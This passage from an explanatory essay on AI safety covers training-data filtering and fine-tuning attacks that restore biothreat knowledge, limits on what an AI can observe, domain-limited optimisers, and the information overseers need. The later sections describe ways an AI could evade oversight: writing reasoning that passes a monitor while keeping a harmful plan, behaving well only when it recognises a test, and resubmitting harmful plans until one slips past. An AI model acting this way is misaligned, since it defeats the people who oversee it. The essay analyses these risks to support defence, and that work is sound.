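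Filtering was especially hard to undo. Developers usually try to suppress dangerous knowledge after training, but several hundred or fewer steps of further training can restore it. The filtered models still showed substantial resistance after 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of biothreat-related text. This fits the theory, since an attacker has to supply the missing knowledge rather than uncover knowledge still in the model. But the attack took only about 17 hours on two processors, so the experiment doesn't show what a determined attacker could achieve.

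The team also trained models on biology papers that another AI had rewritten to contain errors, but this often raised the filtered models' scores instead of lowering them. They suspect that the false papers still taught the models enough about biology to guess well on the tests.

The filtered models could still use the missing facts when someone supplied them, and did well on questions about biology papers when they could read the abstracts. A method that disrupts a model's processing of dangerous topics prevented this, but no defence in the study withstood further training combined with access to the abstracts. An agent with a search tool could therefore look up much of what its developers had withheld. O'Brien and colleagues reply that a person could use the same search tool without the AI, so the AI would add little danger, but this doesn't cover an AI that pursues a harmful goal by itself.

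Filtering training data also can't withhold what a model can infer from the data that remains, and the model may then lack only a little information, like the 50-bit password that opened a million-bit channel.

Developers can restrict information about the present state as well, such as by cutting an AI off from the internet. If the AI then sees only k binary digits, it can cause at most 2ᵏ times the expected harm of the most harmful blind policy. This limit has the same form as the quantilizer's guarantee with q = 1/2ᵏ, but it compares the AI with the most harmful blind policy instead of a trusted one. The limit is useful if every dangerous control has a long random password. It is worthless if a single unlocked switch could cause a disaster, because a blind agent might press that switch.

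### Limiting the domain

A chess program can be far better at chess than any person without being dangerous, because it optimises only its position on the board. Dovetail's *Domain-limited optimization* suggests that people could safely build very powerful optimisers of this kind for other tasks. It compares them with power lines. The energy in a line could do great damage elsewhere, but engineers understand the physics well enough to know that it will stay in the wire.

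Such a system would have a large steering capacity over the variables in its domain and almost none over anything else. This limit would differ in kind from a quantilizer's, since the system could use any number of bits within the domain.

Dovetail presents this as a hypothesis, with no theorem or agreed definition behind it. The domain's boundary is clear for chess, but an AI that designs medicines affects the world through the people who make and take them. Its developers would have to ensure that it chose designs for their medical effects rather than for other effects, such as influencing the company's decisions about the AI. Dovetail also warns that some systems may stay within their domain only temporarily, because they are metastable, like a ball resting in a shallow dip on a hillside. Such states can still last a very long time.

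### What an overseer needs to know

People who oversee an AI need information about it to respond correctly. Suppose that 1% of the software changes an AI proposes are harmful, and an engineer has to approve the safe ones and block the rest. An engineer with no information about individual changes does best, as measured in the theorem about goal distributions, by approving 99% of them at random, which gives a loss of 0.08 bits. An engineer who never makes a mistake must therefore have at least 0.08 bits of information about each change.

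This is a small number, but the bits may be very hard to get. Suppose 100 out of 10,000 changes are harmful. A monitor that judges both safe and harmful changes correctly 99% of the time would supply 0.06 bits per change. It would miss one harmful change, and half of its 198 alarms would be false.

An overseer needs to understand only enough of what the AI knows to tell apart situations that call for different responses. If a safe change and a harmful one look the same to the overseer, they have to be treated the same way, however much other information is available. The same problem arises in testing, where an AI that behaves well only because it recognises the test looks the same as one that would always behave well. The overseer can't tell from the test results which of them to release.

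Interpretability research, which studies what happens inside a neural network, could supply some of the missing information. In the Sokoban experiments, researchers could sometimes read an agent's plan before it moved, and change it. A similar tool might reveal that an AI writing software plans to disable a security check. But overseers may not know which harmful plans to look for, and a decoder may find none because it was built to detect the wrong variable. Inferring an AI's world model from its choices wouldn't be enough either, because a safe AI and a harmful one may make the same predictions but pursue different outcomes.

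Many language models also write out their reasoning before they act, and a person or another AI can read it. This helps only to the extent that the text reflects the model's plan, and the text may not reflect it if the model can do the task without writing down the important steps. OpenAI said in September 2026 that its newest model's reasoning was harder to monitor.

Training an AI to avoid setting off the monitor can make this problem worse. The monitor then acts as a learned reward, and the AI may learn to write reasoning that passes the monitor without giving up the harmful plan.

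Letting an AI try again has a similar effect even without training. If a monitor misses 1% of harmful plans, and its mistakes are independent, an AI that submits 64 harmful plans has a 47% chance of getting at least one through. An overseer who keeps a record of rejected plans could stop the AI long before the 64th attempt.
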